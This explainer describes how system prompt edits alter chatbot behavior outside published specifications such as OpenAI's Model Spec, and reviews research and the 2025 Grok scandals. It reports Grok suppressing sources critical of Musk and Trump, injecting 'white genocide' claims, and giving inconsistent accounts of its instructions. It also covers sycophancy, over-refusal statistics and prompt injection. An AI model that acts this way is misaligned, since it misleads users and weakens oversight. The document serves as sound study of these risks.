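# System prompt edits and other AI behavior changes made without revising the published specification

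## What a published specification fixes and what a system prompt adds

In the AI industry, a specification is a public document that sets out how a company's models should behave, including what they should refuse, whose instructions they should follow, and how candid they should be about what they do not know. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, calls its own a constitution. A system prompt is text that the operator of an AI product places before the user's messages, usually out of the user's sight, and that the model has been trained to treat as instructions.

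The Model Spec changes much more slowly than ChatGPT's system prompt can. OpenAI published the first draft of the Model Spec in May 2024, with *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), and has revised it a few times a year since. *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a reference page at the University of California, San Francisco, links to an edition of December 18, 2025. The newest edition came out on October 29, 2026 and replaced one of August 18, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), so the August text was current for about ten weeks. Someone at OpenAI with the right access can rewrite a sentence in the system prompt in the evening, and by morning the chatbot follows the new wording while the Model Spec stays the same.

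A prompt edit changes the text of a deployed system prompt and leaves the model itself unchanged. A specification revision is a new published version of the specification, which the company adopts by its own procedure for changing it. Whether a prompt edit bypasses the specification or only settles matters outside it depends on what the specification fixes.

### The layers under a chatbot's answer

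A model's behavior starts with its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds to a given input. The company first trains the model on a very large body of text, then adjusts the weights in post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and shapes its conversational style. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that post-training often needs different techniques for instruction-following, safety boundaries, personality and the expression of uncertainty, and that each can go wrong in its own way. After the company deploys a model, the weights don't change until it releases another version.

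The system prompt arrives later, with the conversation. The model receives a list of messages, each labeled with its source. The October 27, 2025 edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives five labels: system for messages OpenAI adds, developer for messages from the business that built the application, user, assistant for the model's own replies, and tool for the output of programs. The same edition warns that developers who use OpenAI's models in their own software may not know that a system message exists or what it contains. Developers do sometimes notice. The title of a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, active in February 2026, complains that OpenAI's insertion of a date into the prompt breaks evaluations, the tests developers use to check a model's answers. One complaint is little evidence of how common this is, but it illustrates how even a trivial insertion can matter to a developer.

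The model also picks up text as it works, such as search results, files, memories of earlier chats and replies from other programs. By default this text carries no authority as instruction, but it can determine what the model does. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, discusses an example from the newest Model Spec in his November 2026 comparison of it with its predecessor. A user asks for chicken pad Thai from somewhere nearby, under $20. The model can see an old order confirmation in which the user mentioned a severe peanut allergy. Under the Model Spec, the model should find a restaurant and then ask whether to add a note about the allergy. Ordering without mentioning the allergy is a failure, and so is telling the restaurant about it without asking the user. Without the old confirmation, the right behavior would have been to place the order.

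Product defaults are settings that a company chooses and most users never touch. They include which model answers, how long a reply may run, and the reasoning effort, meaning how long the model works through a problem before it replies. ChatGPT also cuts very long conversations down to the newest and most relevant parts, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know which parts the model can still see. Such a default can make a chatbot seem forgetful or careless even though nobody has changed its weights or prompt.

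| Layer | Who can change it | Can users see the change? | Does a specification revision normally go with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights from initial training | The company that trains the model | Yes, if the company announces a new model | Not as such, though new abilities often lead to new rules |
| Post-training | The company that trains the model | Only in the answers, unless the company publishes a note | Sometimes; the company trains toward the specification, but on its own schedule |
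| System prompt | The company for its own apps; outside developers for theirs | Rarely, unless the company publishes the text | No |
| Retrieved text and tools | The company or developer picks the tools; users and websites supply much of the text | In part, where the app shows sources or tool output | No, unless a new kind of tool calls for new rules |
| Product defaults | The company; the user too, where the app offers a setting | In part | Rarely |

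The specification is not one of the layers. It affects an answer only when somebody acts on it, chiefly by training the model toward it, which takes time. OpenAI says it usually writes the Model Spec to run zero to three months ahead of what its models do. A company can also time a product change to coincide with a revision. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. According to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, it automatically places there anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 or whom its system estimates to be under 18. The Model Spec edition of the same date, as Infobae notes, added clarifications on how models should deal with adolescents. The matching dates suggest coordination, but this was a large public launch, which companies do not hold for a changed sentence in a prompt.

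### What a specification is for

OpenAI's essay of March 2026 is its fullest account of its reasons for having a Model Spec. According to the essay, the spec lets outsiders tell whether an odd behavior is a bug or something the company intended. It also gives staff in research, legal, safety and product teams a common vocabulary and a way to propose and review changes. Explicit rules make up for what a model cannot work out alone, since it has only the current interaction to go on and seldom has information about who is asking or how the answer will be used. The document also serves as a list of things to measure. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which accompanied the major revision of February 2025, described a first collection of test prompts, some of them model-generated, for measuring how well models follow each principle. Guo and Wolfe (2026), writing for OpenAI, released the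 first full version of such a test suite in March 2026.

OpenAI calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation", meaning that it describes the behavior the company wants without tying it to a training recipe or an internal format, which may change while the aim stays the same. OpenAI could therefore produce the same behavior by retraining a model or by adding a line to a prompt, and a reader of the Model Spec could not tell which. According to the essay, the document also covers only the model and not the entire product, which includes memory, users' custom instructions, monitoring and the enforcement of usage policies. A model's test scores therefore may not hold for ChatGPT with these additions in place.

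According to the October 2025 edition, the public version may also leave out some details, though OpenAI maintains that it is fully consistent with intended model behavior. Some rules are in more detailed policies under it.

One reason OpenAI gives for publishing its rules is that they "constrain change by requiring any change to be explicit." This works for the text itself. The October 2026 edition came with a log of changes, and thezvi could compare the old and new wording and complain, for instance, that OpenAI had dropped whole sections on loving humanity and being curious under the heading of retired style guidance. But a company can change a model's behavior without changing the published wording. A prompt edit alters no published rule, and if the company keeps its prompts private, outsiders can't compare the old prompt with the new one.

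The Model Spec also doesn't let a reader trace a strange answer to its cause. OpenAI said in March 2026 that its models did not yet fully match the document, and it repeated this in October, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports. The March essay lists the ordinary reasons: training lags behind the text, training accidentally teaches something else, no training covers every case, and a model that gave the right answers in training may have learned them for the wrong reasons. A user who catches ChatGPT flattering them can learn from the Model Spec that OpenAI does not want this, but not whether a training fault or a recent system prompt edit caused it.

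### Authority levels, and where the company's own messages stand

The Model Spec gives every instruction an authority level, a rank that determines which one takes precedence when instructions conflict. OpenAI calls the whole ordering the chain of command.

In the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, root rules rank highest, and nothing in a conversation can override them. They are mostly prohibitions, such as the one on helping with catastrophic weapons, and they come only from the Model Spec and its detailed policies. Below root is the system level, for rules that OpenAI may want to vary between products or between groups of users such as minors. Only OpenAI can issue instructions at this level, through the Model Spec, its policies or a system message. Developers come next, then users. Guidelines come last, and context alone can override them. For example, a user who asks for a realistic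 pirate implicitly sets aside the guideline against swearing. Tool output, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority.

The model is supposed to handle a request roughly as follows. It collects every instruction that might be relevant, from the Model Spec and from the plain text of the system, developer and user messages. Each instruction takes the rank of its source. The model then discards any instruction that conflicts with the letter or evident intent of a higher-ranked one, that a later message at the same level has replaced, or that looks like a mistake. If two root principles conflict, it should do nothing. The model should refuse to help make a bomb because that request conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction. It can roast a user who asks for it, because the rule against abusing users ranks low enough for a user to waive.

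OpenAI's system messages rank below root rules and above instructions from anyone outside the company. They cannot lift a root prohibition, but they can override developer and user requests, as well as the Model Spec's own provisions from the system level down. In ChatGPT, OpenAI may also write developer messages, so its text can reach the model at more than one rank.

This arrangement improves on the February 2025 edition, which had a single top level, called platform. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi objected that anyone with access to platform-level rules could take over the system and direct it toward any objective. Now that root and system are separate levels, write access to a system message no longer gives someone that power, provided the training works, though whoever controls the Model Spec and its policies still has it.

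OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, announces the newest edition, which is reorganized around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America mentions an updated chain of command. Thezvi compared the old and new editions and judged the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged, with the Model Spec still the only source of root-level instructions. On that reading, system messages keep their previous place.

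He did find that the requirement that a model control the side effects of its actions, such as deleting files nobody asked it to delete, had moved from root level to user level. He was sorry about the change, although Opus, the Anthropic model he consulted, thought it made no practical difference given what users could already authorize. It does make a difference on paper for prompt edits. A system message can relax a user-level default but not a root rule, so this revision to the specification widened what a prompt edit may do.

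### Anthropic's constitution and its prompts

Anthropic also keeps its published specification, the constitution, separate from its system prompts. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes the constitution as a written set of principles that guides Claude's behavior and makes the values behind it more visible. Anthropic uses it in training, so it affects Claude through the model's weights. The system prompts of the Claude apps reach the model only at the start of a conversation, and Anthropic can change them without revising the constitution. thezvi contrasts OpenAI's Model Spec, which consists of rules of action, with the constitution, which emphasizes character and virtue, and thinks the October 2026 revision if anything widened the gap. A prompt is therefore easier to check against the Model Spec, because a line either breaks a rule such as "do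 not take a side unless asked" or does not, while people can argue at length about whether a line fits good character.

### Three kinds of prompt edit

Some system prompt edits settle matters that the published specification leaves open. For example, a company might write, "In the mobile app, keep answers under 120 words unless the user asks for more." A specification doesn't need to set the length of replies on a phone, and if a company revised it for every such choice, it would soon be so long that few people would read it. The room for such edits grew in October 2026, when OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance on the ground that style should adapt to what people prefer. Until a user has shown a preference, a system prompt is an obvious place to set a default. People disagree about what counts as style, however, as the complaint about curiosity and love of humanity shows.

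An edit can also contradict the specification. Suppose a company adds: "When users ask about headphones, recommend our partner's brand first and do not mention the partnership." OpenAI has said publicly that it intends to optimize answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue, and that it will never intentionally use system messages to compromise objectivity in ChatGPT. Adding this line to ChatGPT's system prompt would break both commitments.

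The chain of command would not necessarily stop the headphone line, however. Objectivity is a user-level default in the Model Spec, and a system message outranks it, so the ranking gives a well-trained model little reason to refuse. An edit that told the model to help build a bomb would conflict with a root rule, and the model should ignore it. The main protection against the headphone line is the company's promise, which binds the people who write the prompt. Not every override is a contradiction in this sense, because much of the Model Spec consists of defaults that OpenAI expects others to change. A developer whose debating app tells the model to argue one side, for example, is using the document as intended.

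The remaining kind of prompt edit corrects behavior that departs from the specification. An example is "Do not say that the tests passed unless you have run them." Under the Model Spec, the model should already be truthful about what it has done, so the line adds nothing to the published standard and only corrects a habit left over from training. OpenAI says it treats behavior that was accidentally taught in training and conflicts with the Model Spec as a serious bug, to be fixed by changing either the behavior or the document. A prompt edit is the quick way to change the behavior, but the fault stays in the weights and may return when someone deletes the line or a developer uses the same model without it.

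You can't always classify an edit from its wording alone. "Be direct and do not flatter" would be a correction if the model had begun to flatter people, and otherwise little more than a choice of tone. "Present the conservative case" is legitimate in the debating app but a breach of the specification in ChatGPT's own system message. Classifying an edit requires the specification as it stood that day, the product in which the line appeared, and some record of how the model behaved beforehand. Outsiders can look up the specification, but the company usually holds the record of earlier behavior, and often the prompt too.

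## How a system prompt edit changes a model's behavior

### One edit, step by step

Suppose a company decides that 120 words is still too long for a phone screen and lowers the limit in its mobile app to 80. An employee changes one number in the template, a text file with blanks in it. When a user sends a message, the app's software fills in the blanks with the date, the tools the model may use in that product and sometimes details about the user, such as a name, a location or notes from earlier chats. It also includes or omits whole passages depending on the product, so the phone app gets the 80-word line and the website does not. The model reads the resulting text, not the template.

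The software puts the finished system prompt in front of the user's message and sends everything to the model. In many products, more than one company has written part of that prompt. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position is Power* that each company sees only its own part. Edits by two companies can therefore end up in the same prompt without anyone having read them together.

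The model receives the system prompt and the conversation as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, with markers between the system prompt and the user's message. It writes its reply one token at a time. If s is the system prompt, u the conversation so far and y₁, y₂ and so on the tokens of the reply, the weights define a probability for each next token, P(yₜ | s, u, y₁ … yₜ₋₁). The probability of a whole reply is the product of these terms. A prompt edit changes s but not the weights, so the function P stays the same. Because s appears in every term, the edit can affect every token. The effect also builds up, since each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. For example, a reply that opens with "Briefly" will probably stay brief.

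The same system prompt precedes every conversation in the product, so a line an employee writes for one situation also applies to all the others. Chat services generally resend the whole conversation to the model at every turn, so in some apps an edit takes effect partway through a chat that began under the old prompt. The user sees only that the answers have changed. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) points out that people learn how to phrase their requests from the answers they get, and may attribute the effects of someone's choice of prompt to the model itself.

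### Ranking instructions is a trained habit

Nothing in this computation forces the model to follow the system text over the user's. Both are tokens in one sequence, and the model prioritizes the system text only as far as it was trained to. In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI generated artificial conflicts between higher-ranked and lower-ranked instructions and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow the higher-ranked ones. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) reports that this made the model better at following the ranking and at resisting prompt injection, in which someone hides commands in text the model reads.

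Tests on models from early 2025 were discouraging. In *Control Illusion* (2025), models followed a single formatting constraint between 74.8 and 90.8 percent of the time when nothing contradicted it. When the system prompt and the user gave incompatible instructions, the models did not reliably follow the system prompt. In *IHEval* (2025), adding a paragraph that told the model to prioritize the system message, then the user, then earlier conversation and tool output brought no noticeable improvement.

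Newer models still differ widely in how they handle conflicting instructions. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) wrote 1,080 scenarios with up to five mutually exclusive instructions in each, and varied only how the instructions reached the model. They collected 1,887,356 replies from 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. When two conflicting lines were in the same message, models followed the first one between 72 and 95 percent of the time, depending on the model. When the lines came in separate messages, they followed the earlier one only 23 to 63 percent of the time. A policy in the opening system message lost most conflicts with later lines in every model tested from Alibaba's Qwen family, but on OpenAI's gpt-oss it won most of the conflicts in which the model acted at all. The experiment does not cover closed models such as ChatGPT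 or Claude, but it suggests that the strength of an instruction depends on its place in the text and on the model.

### Why the wording is a poor guide

A new line also has to work with the lines already in the prompt. Mason (2026), in *Arbiter*, divided the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, into 56 blocks and checked them against each other for contradictions, overlaps and unclear priorities. He found 21 patterns of interference, and a simple automatic check of the text would have caught 20 of them without a language model. *Imperative Interference* (2026), which reuses the same 56 blocks, notes that Mason's method did not measure how the model responded to these contradictions.

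The same work sorts the blocks by whether a tester could remove them. Removing 34 of them would break the tools or the security rules, which leaves 22 to switch on and off. Those 22 allow more than four million combinations, so in practice a company tests a new line against that week's version of the prompt. A later edit elsewhere in the prompt can undo the result.

Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes such clashes in the company's own use of the product. In single requests, one instruction told Claude to leave documentation as appropriate and another told it not to add comments. The instructions came from the system prompt, the user and the optional instruction files that Claude Code loads. Claude could generally work out what the user wanted, but it had to think harder. A clash like this can make a response slower and more expensive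 even when the final answer is right, and it would not be apparent from the new line alone.

### How far system prompts move the answers

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, studied refusals by changing only the system prompt and keeping each user request fixed. They wrote prompts with eight priorities, including refusing, answering directly, asking for clarification and offering a safe alternative. They expressed each priority at three levels of precision and in three wordings, and ran the prompts on 13 models.

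A model that refuses more often may have become better at spotting dangerous requests, or it may just refuse more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth distinguished these cases with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. Let H be the share of unsafe requests the model refuses, let FA be the share of safe requests it refuses, and let z turn a share into the matching point on a normal curve. Discriminability, d′ = z(H) − z(FA), measures how well the refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones. The criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)], measures reluctance to refuse, so a lower value means more refusals of both safe and unsafe requests.

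Prompts mostly changed the criterion. It averaged 0.302 under prompts that stressed refusing and 0.553 under prompts that stressed answering, and it was lower under the refusing prompts for all 13 models. If discriminability (d′) is held at 2.4, roughly the study's average, these values correspond to refusing 82 percent of unsafe requests and 7 percent of safe ones under the refusing prompts, compared with 74 percent and 4 percent under the answering prompts. Discriminability depended mainly on the model. Prompts with explicit conditions, or with a default for doubtful cases, also made models refuse more without making them reliably better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones.

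The study has weaknesses. Its only proprietary models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received only 28 to 30 requests each, while the open-weight models received 850. A small language model sorted the replies into categories, and a person who checked 105 of them agreed with it on 72. Each prompt also had a single priority, which is rare in real prompts.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested how system prompts affect flattery in eight models, including current commercial ones. A simulated user argued with each model over five exchanges, for example by pressing it to support a claim that the evidence did not bear out. The 500 scenarios tested separately for flattering or giving way to the user and for ignoring or distorting what the user had said about their own feelings. With an ordinary baseline prompt, the models flattered or gave way in 26 to 64 percent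 of the scenarios that tested for it. A prompt that told them to put accuracy first cut this rate by 24 to 57 percentage points. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate fell from 64.4 to 7.4 percent, and GPT-6 Astra's from 27.4 to 3.1 percent.

The same prompt made the models colder, though it contained no instruction to be cold. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed to respond properly to the user's feelings in 41.8 percent of the relevant scenarios, up from 5.5 percent. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate rose from 0.9 percent to 15.5 percent. A shorter accuracy prompt also made three of the four models that Pulipaka and colleagues tried it on colder, and a version that explicitly allowed warmth still made two colder. They then wrote a longer prompt that asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth. It cut flattery by roughly half or more on four models without making them colder, although the accuracy prompt cut flattery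 further. They had tuned the longer prompt by hand against their own scoring rules, so the result shows what careful work can achieve on that test but little about other settings. An employee who measured only flattery would have missed the coldness that the accuracy prompt caused.

Neumann and colleagues told six commercial models from 2024 that they were talking to a member of one of 50 groups, such as socialists, Muslims or union leaders. They put this information in either the system prompt or the user's message, then asked the model to describe each of the groups. An automatic classifier scored how negative each description was. They measured bias as the gap between the most and least negative descriptions of the same group across audiences, averaged over all the groups. The gap was larger for five of the six models when the information was in the system prompt, by 0.335 for Claude 3.5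 Sonnet and 0.127 for GPT-4o. There was practically no difference for GPT-4o mini.

When told in the system prompt that its audience was a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet called centrists defenders of worker exploitation. When the user said "I am a socialist" instead, it described centrists as people who draw on ideas from both sides. In a second test, six models ranked cases for scarce resources, such as organ transplants. For five of them, the system prompt moved the ranking further from the neutral one than the user's message did.

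Part of the gap that Neumann and colleagues attribute to placement may, however, come from an additional instruction. The system version also told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", and the user version had no such sentence. This is little comfort to an employee who edits prompts, because a short, well-meant sentence about tailoring answers to the audience was enough to produce contempt for other groups.

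Results on political slant are mixed. *Political Plasticity* (2026) reports limited success with simple system prompts that assigned the model an ideology, after which the experiment added a description of where that ideology stands on specific topics. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that assigning personas to open-weight models did change their scores on a political questionnaire, and that the larger models' scores moved over a wider range. Both studies use fixed questions with short answers, so they don't show how a line in a system prompt would affect an ordinary conversation about taxes or abortion.

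### What a prompt edit leaves as it was

Across these experiments, prompts shift tone, willingness and emphasis more easily than ability. The refusal study is the clearest case, because better wording did not make a model better at recognizing dangerous requests. *OffTopicEval* (2025) found a similar pattern in single-purpose assistants by splitting a system prompt into eight paragraphs and adding them one at a time. Accuracy on the assistant's proper task barely changed, staying between 96 and 99 percent for Llama 3.3 70B, but refusals of off-topic requests changed much more. Qwen-3 30B's refusals of the harder, adapted off-topic requests rose from 2.5 to 23.5 percent, while Mistral 24B, which already refused 88.9 percent of the direct ones, gained little from the longer prompt. Beyond some length, the improvement leveled off or reversed.

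When a prompt changes a model's behavior, it usually makes that behavior more likely but does not guarantee it. In the Gupta and Tanwisuth experiment, prompts that asked for clarifying questions raised their share from 32 to 47 percent of replies, so most replies still contained none. Prompts that told the model to treat quoted text as data and not as commands raised the corresponding behavior from 0.23 to 0.96 percent. Gupta and Tanwisuth's refusal figures also suggest that prompts have a limited effect, since an instruction to refuse harmful requests did not change the outcome for many requests, including both those the model already refused and those it already answered.

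### The 80 percent cut

A prompt written for one model may work badly for the next if the same line affects them differently. Anthropic acted on this in July 2026, when it removed more than 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Thariq Shihipar, a member of its technical staff, wrote in a company post that there was "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations".

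Shihipar explains that many of the rules guarded against mistakes that older models made. The earlier prompt told Claude to write no comments in code by default, and never more than one short line. This was wrong for some users and some complicated code, but Anthropic accepted that because older models often wrote incorrect comments. The new prompt tells Claude to match the commenting, naming and style of the surrounding code. Anthropic also removed examples, which Shihipar says had come to limit newer models to a narrow range of solutions. It removed repeated instructions as well, which earlier models had sometimes needed because they were more likely to follow text near the end of their context.

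The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* reports Shihipar's account of how system prompts have changed. Early models needed short prompts with many examples and strict prohibitions. Prompts grew as models became better at understanding them, and now they are shrinking again. The newest models do some things without instructions that earlier models needed the prompt for.

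Anthropic moved some of the text counted in the figure instead of deleting it. It put instructions on code review and verification into separate files that Claude loads when needed, and moved guidance on tools into the tools' descriptions. The claim of no loss is based on Anthropic's own coding tests, which may miss changes in manner or caution, and the post gives no numbers for them. The post announced a very large change to the system prompt of a widely used product but does not mention Anthropic's constitution.

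Changing the prompt along with the model is also normal on a smaller scale. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, compared the prompts that Anthropic publishes for its chat app and found that the April 2026 model came with an updated one. A difference that users notice after such a launch may therefore come from the model or the prompt.

### Prompt edit, rollback or retraining

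A company can also address unwanted behavior by rolling the model back to an earlier version or by training the behavior out. OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins because, according to the company's *Where the goblins came from*, a training reward connected with a "Nerdy" personality option had favored creature words. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered those words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and employees testing it in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, noticed the goblins immediately.

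OpenAI added a line to the Codex system prompt that rules out mentions of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* found the line in the text that OpenAI publishes with the program. OpenAI also gives users a command that starts Codex with the creatures allowed. Like any correction made by prompt, the line doesn't change the model's weights, so the habit of mentioning these creatures remains in them.

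Outsiders can sometimes detect a change even when the company publishes nothing. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) ask a model the same open-ended questions many times on two occasions, convert the answers into numerical vectors that represent their meaning, and compare the average vector from each occasion. To see whether the difference could be chance, they repeatedly shuffle the answers between the two sets and count how often the shuffled sets differ as much as the real ones. The method classified 95 to 100 percent of comparisons correctly in tests with system prompts they had given a religious or conspiratorial slant, and all 50 comparisons correctly in a test with Grok 4's real system prompt.

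The method works less well for continuous monitoring. At the 5 percent threshold that Kröger and Barkett use, an auditor who tested an unchanged product every day would expect about 18 false alarms a year. The test also assumes that the model stays fixed, so an auditor cannot tell from an alarm whether the company edited a prompt or swapped the weights. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) ran into this problem with xAI's Grok. In February 2026, Grok 3 took a position in 8 percent or fewer of its first answers to a question about abortion. In July, Grok 4.3 gave 34 percent of strongly liberal users a position in its first answer. The paper could not determine whether xAI had intended this, and further investigation was impossible because Grok 3 was no longer available to query. The dispute over what caused Grok's posts of July 2025 involves similar uncertainty.

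The times below are rough, since they depend on how much testing a company does before it releases a change.

| | Prompt edit | Model rollback | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to take effect | Minutes to hours after someone approves the text | Hours to days, if the company has kept the old version ready to run | Weeks to months, and longer if the next model is already in training |
| Reach | Every conversation in the products that use the template, but not developers' apps with their own prompts | Every product that runs the withdrawn version | Every product and developer that moves to the new model |
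| Reversibility | Easy: someone restores the old line | The company can bring the newer version back, but loses its other improvements in the meantime | Hard: the company must return to the old weights or train again |
| Visibility to outsiders | Direct only if the company publishes its prompts; otherwise through repeated tests of the answers | Usually through an announcement; otherwise through the same tests | Usually through a new model name, which does not explain why a particular behavior changed |

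## The Grok prompt changes of 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It has its own app and an account on X, the social network Musk controls, where anyone can tag it in a post and get a short public reply. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes how X users began asking it to judge their arguments. When xAI changes the X bot's instructions, the effects appear in public replies that anyone can compare.

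Between February and July 2025, xAI blamed three Grok scandals on the bot's instructions. In February it pointed to an employee who had acted without permission, in May to an unnamed person who had bypassed its review process, and in July to retired instructions that a software update had reactivated. In July it also published prompt edits that it stood behind, some of which may have contributed to that month's scandal.

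### February: a line about misinformation

xAI released Grok 3 in mid-February 2025. Its "Think" setting displays the chain of thought, the working text a model writes before its answer. Over the weekend of February 22 and 23, users reported that they had turned this setting on and asked, "Who is the biggest misinformation spreader?" In the chain of thought, Grok noted an explicit instruction not to mention Donald Trump or Elon Musk. TechCrunch's *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions of Trump* (2025) describes reproducing this once.

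The line in the system prompt told Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* credits the discovery to screenshots from Wyatt Walls, an X user who posts about AI and law. According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), the line was part of Grok's search instructions, so it told Grok which evidence to disregard rather than which opinion to hold. Someone who asked the question without the Think setting would have seen only an answer naming other people.

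The line did not work reliably. Walls briefly got around it, and Grok replied with a profane lecture addressed to both men about the "wild shit" they post. This fits the experiments on conflicting instructions, in which a system prompt made a behavior more likely but did not guarantee it.

By Sunday morning, February 23, Grok was naming Trump again. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder who led its engineering, confirmed the edit that day in posts on X. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes his explanation that an employee had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation." Babuschkin added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI had reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out. He argued that the system had worked because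 xAI let users see Grok's prompt.

Outsiders could verify that the line existed and that Grok's behavior changed back, but not who had written the line, when it was added, or whether anyone had encouraged it. There was a plausible motive for a hasty edit. The week before, users had shared screenshots in which Grok said that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty, and Babuschkin had announced a patch for that too, so staff were already changing what Grok wrote about the company's owner.

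Removing the line did not bring back the earlier answers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports tests from April in which Grok no longer described Musk and Trump as leading sources of misinformation on X, although xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. The article suggests that xAI may have been using other controls, such as further training. That is possible, but Grok also searches the web and X, so its answers can change with the search results. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for more openness about controls other than the prompt.

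### May: South Africa in every reply

The claim that white farmers in South Africa are victims of genocide has circulated on the far right for years. South African courts have rejected it, and Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, found no evidence for it. Musk, who was born in South Africa, has repeatedly promoted the claim. On May 13, 2025, he shared a video of white crosses along a South African road, which the original poster said stood for murdered white farmers. X users asked Grok whether this was true. According to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*, Grok replied that the crosses commemorate murdered farmers of every race.

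At about 3:15 AM Pacific time the next morning, someone changed the reply bot's prompt. For several hours that Wednesday, Grok brought up "white genocide" in answers about baseball, cartoons, Medicaid and a photo of a dog.

404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) recounts that when a baseball podcast asked for the player Gunnar Henderson's statistics, Grok supplied them and then discussed attacks on white farmers. Asked about the salary of another player, Max Scherzer, Grok did not mention baseball at all. Fortune (2025) quotes a reply that combined video game tips and the dispute over South Africa in one paragraph. When users complained that Grok was off topic, it would apologize and then return to South Africa.

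Many of these replies did not endorse the claim. In the Scherzer reply, Grok called it "highly debated" and noted that South African courts and officials had described it as imagined. In several others, Grok said it had instructions to treat the genocide as real. If such an instruction existed, it was much more effective at making Grok raise the subject than at changing what Grok wrote about it.

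Aric Toler, a reporter at the *New York Times*, was the first to document the pattern, on May 14, and CNBC and Gizmodo reproduced it. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted. xAI restored the previous prompt. It ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, then posted an explanation on X late on Thursday, May 15.

xAI said in its statement that the change was an "unauthorized modification" that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated its "internal policies and core values." Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that someone had circumvented its code review for prompt changes. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, tighten review and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

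The edit violated internal policies, so outsiders had no text to compare it with. Critics could have compared a similar edit at OpenAI or Anthropic with the company's published specification.

xAI also did not quote the line. The only version in circulation came from Grok itself, which gave the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci what it presented as the text. Platformer warned against trusting this, since chatbots make things up. Grok's other statements about its instructions were also inconsistent. While some replies attributed the topic to an instruction, Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that when CNBC asked directly whether xAI had programmed it to promote the idea, Grok denied it.

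Before the statement, two computer scientists told 404 Media that the change was likely made in the system prompt, because editing it is the fastest way to alter a bot's output if one doesn't care about side effects. Platformer contrasts this with an experiment in which Anthropic made Claude obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic had to find the model's internal features that represented the bridge and amplify them, which is far more work than adding a sentence to a prompt.

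### Who made the May edit

xAI has never publicly identified the person who made the May edit, as far as the coverage of 2025 shows. Several accounts nevertheless fill the gap. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* attributes the change to an xAI employee on the company's authority, and The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* attributes it to a staffer acting alone. xAI's wording was less definite. It promised measures so that employees could not modify the prompt without review, which implies that an employee did so in this case, but its description of the change itself names no actor.

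Gizmodo noted that the edit was made at 3:15 AM in California and suggested, on circumstantial evidence, that Musk might have been behind it. Grok had contradicted him in public the day before, he had a record of demanding changes at X when he was displeased, and he was traveling in the Middle East, where it was early afternoon. Gizmodo acknowledged that it had no proof and that employees might have made the edit unasked to please their boss. The timing is weak evidence, because many engineers are awake at that hour or work in other time zones.

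It is also unclear what had changed since February. Babuschkin said then that an employee had altered the prompt without asking anyone, which suggests that nothing prevented it. In May, xAI referred to an existing review process. Either the company had introduced the process in between or the February employee had also ignored it. In both cases, one person could still change what the bot posted across X.

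Around the same time, Grok expressed doubt that six million Jews had died in the Holocaust, suggesting that political interests might have manipulated the number. xAI did not say whether this was related to the unauthorized edit. The Decoder thought it might be a side effect, since the edit reportedly told Grok to be skeptical of mainstream narratives.

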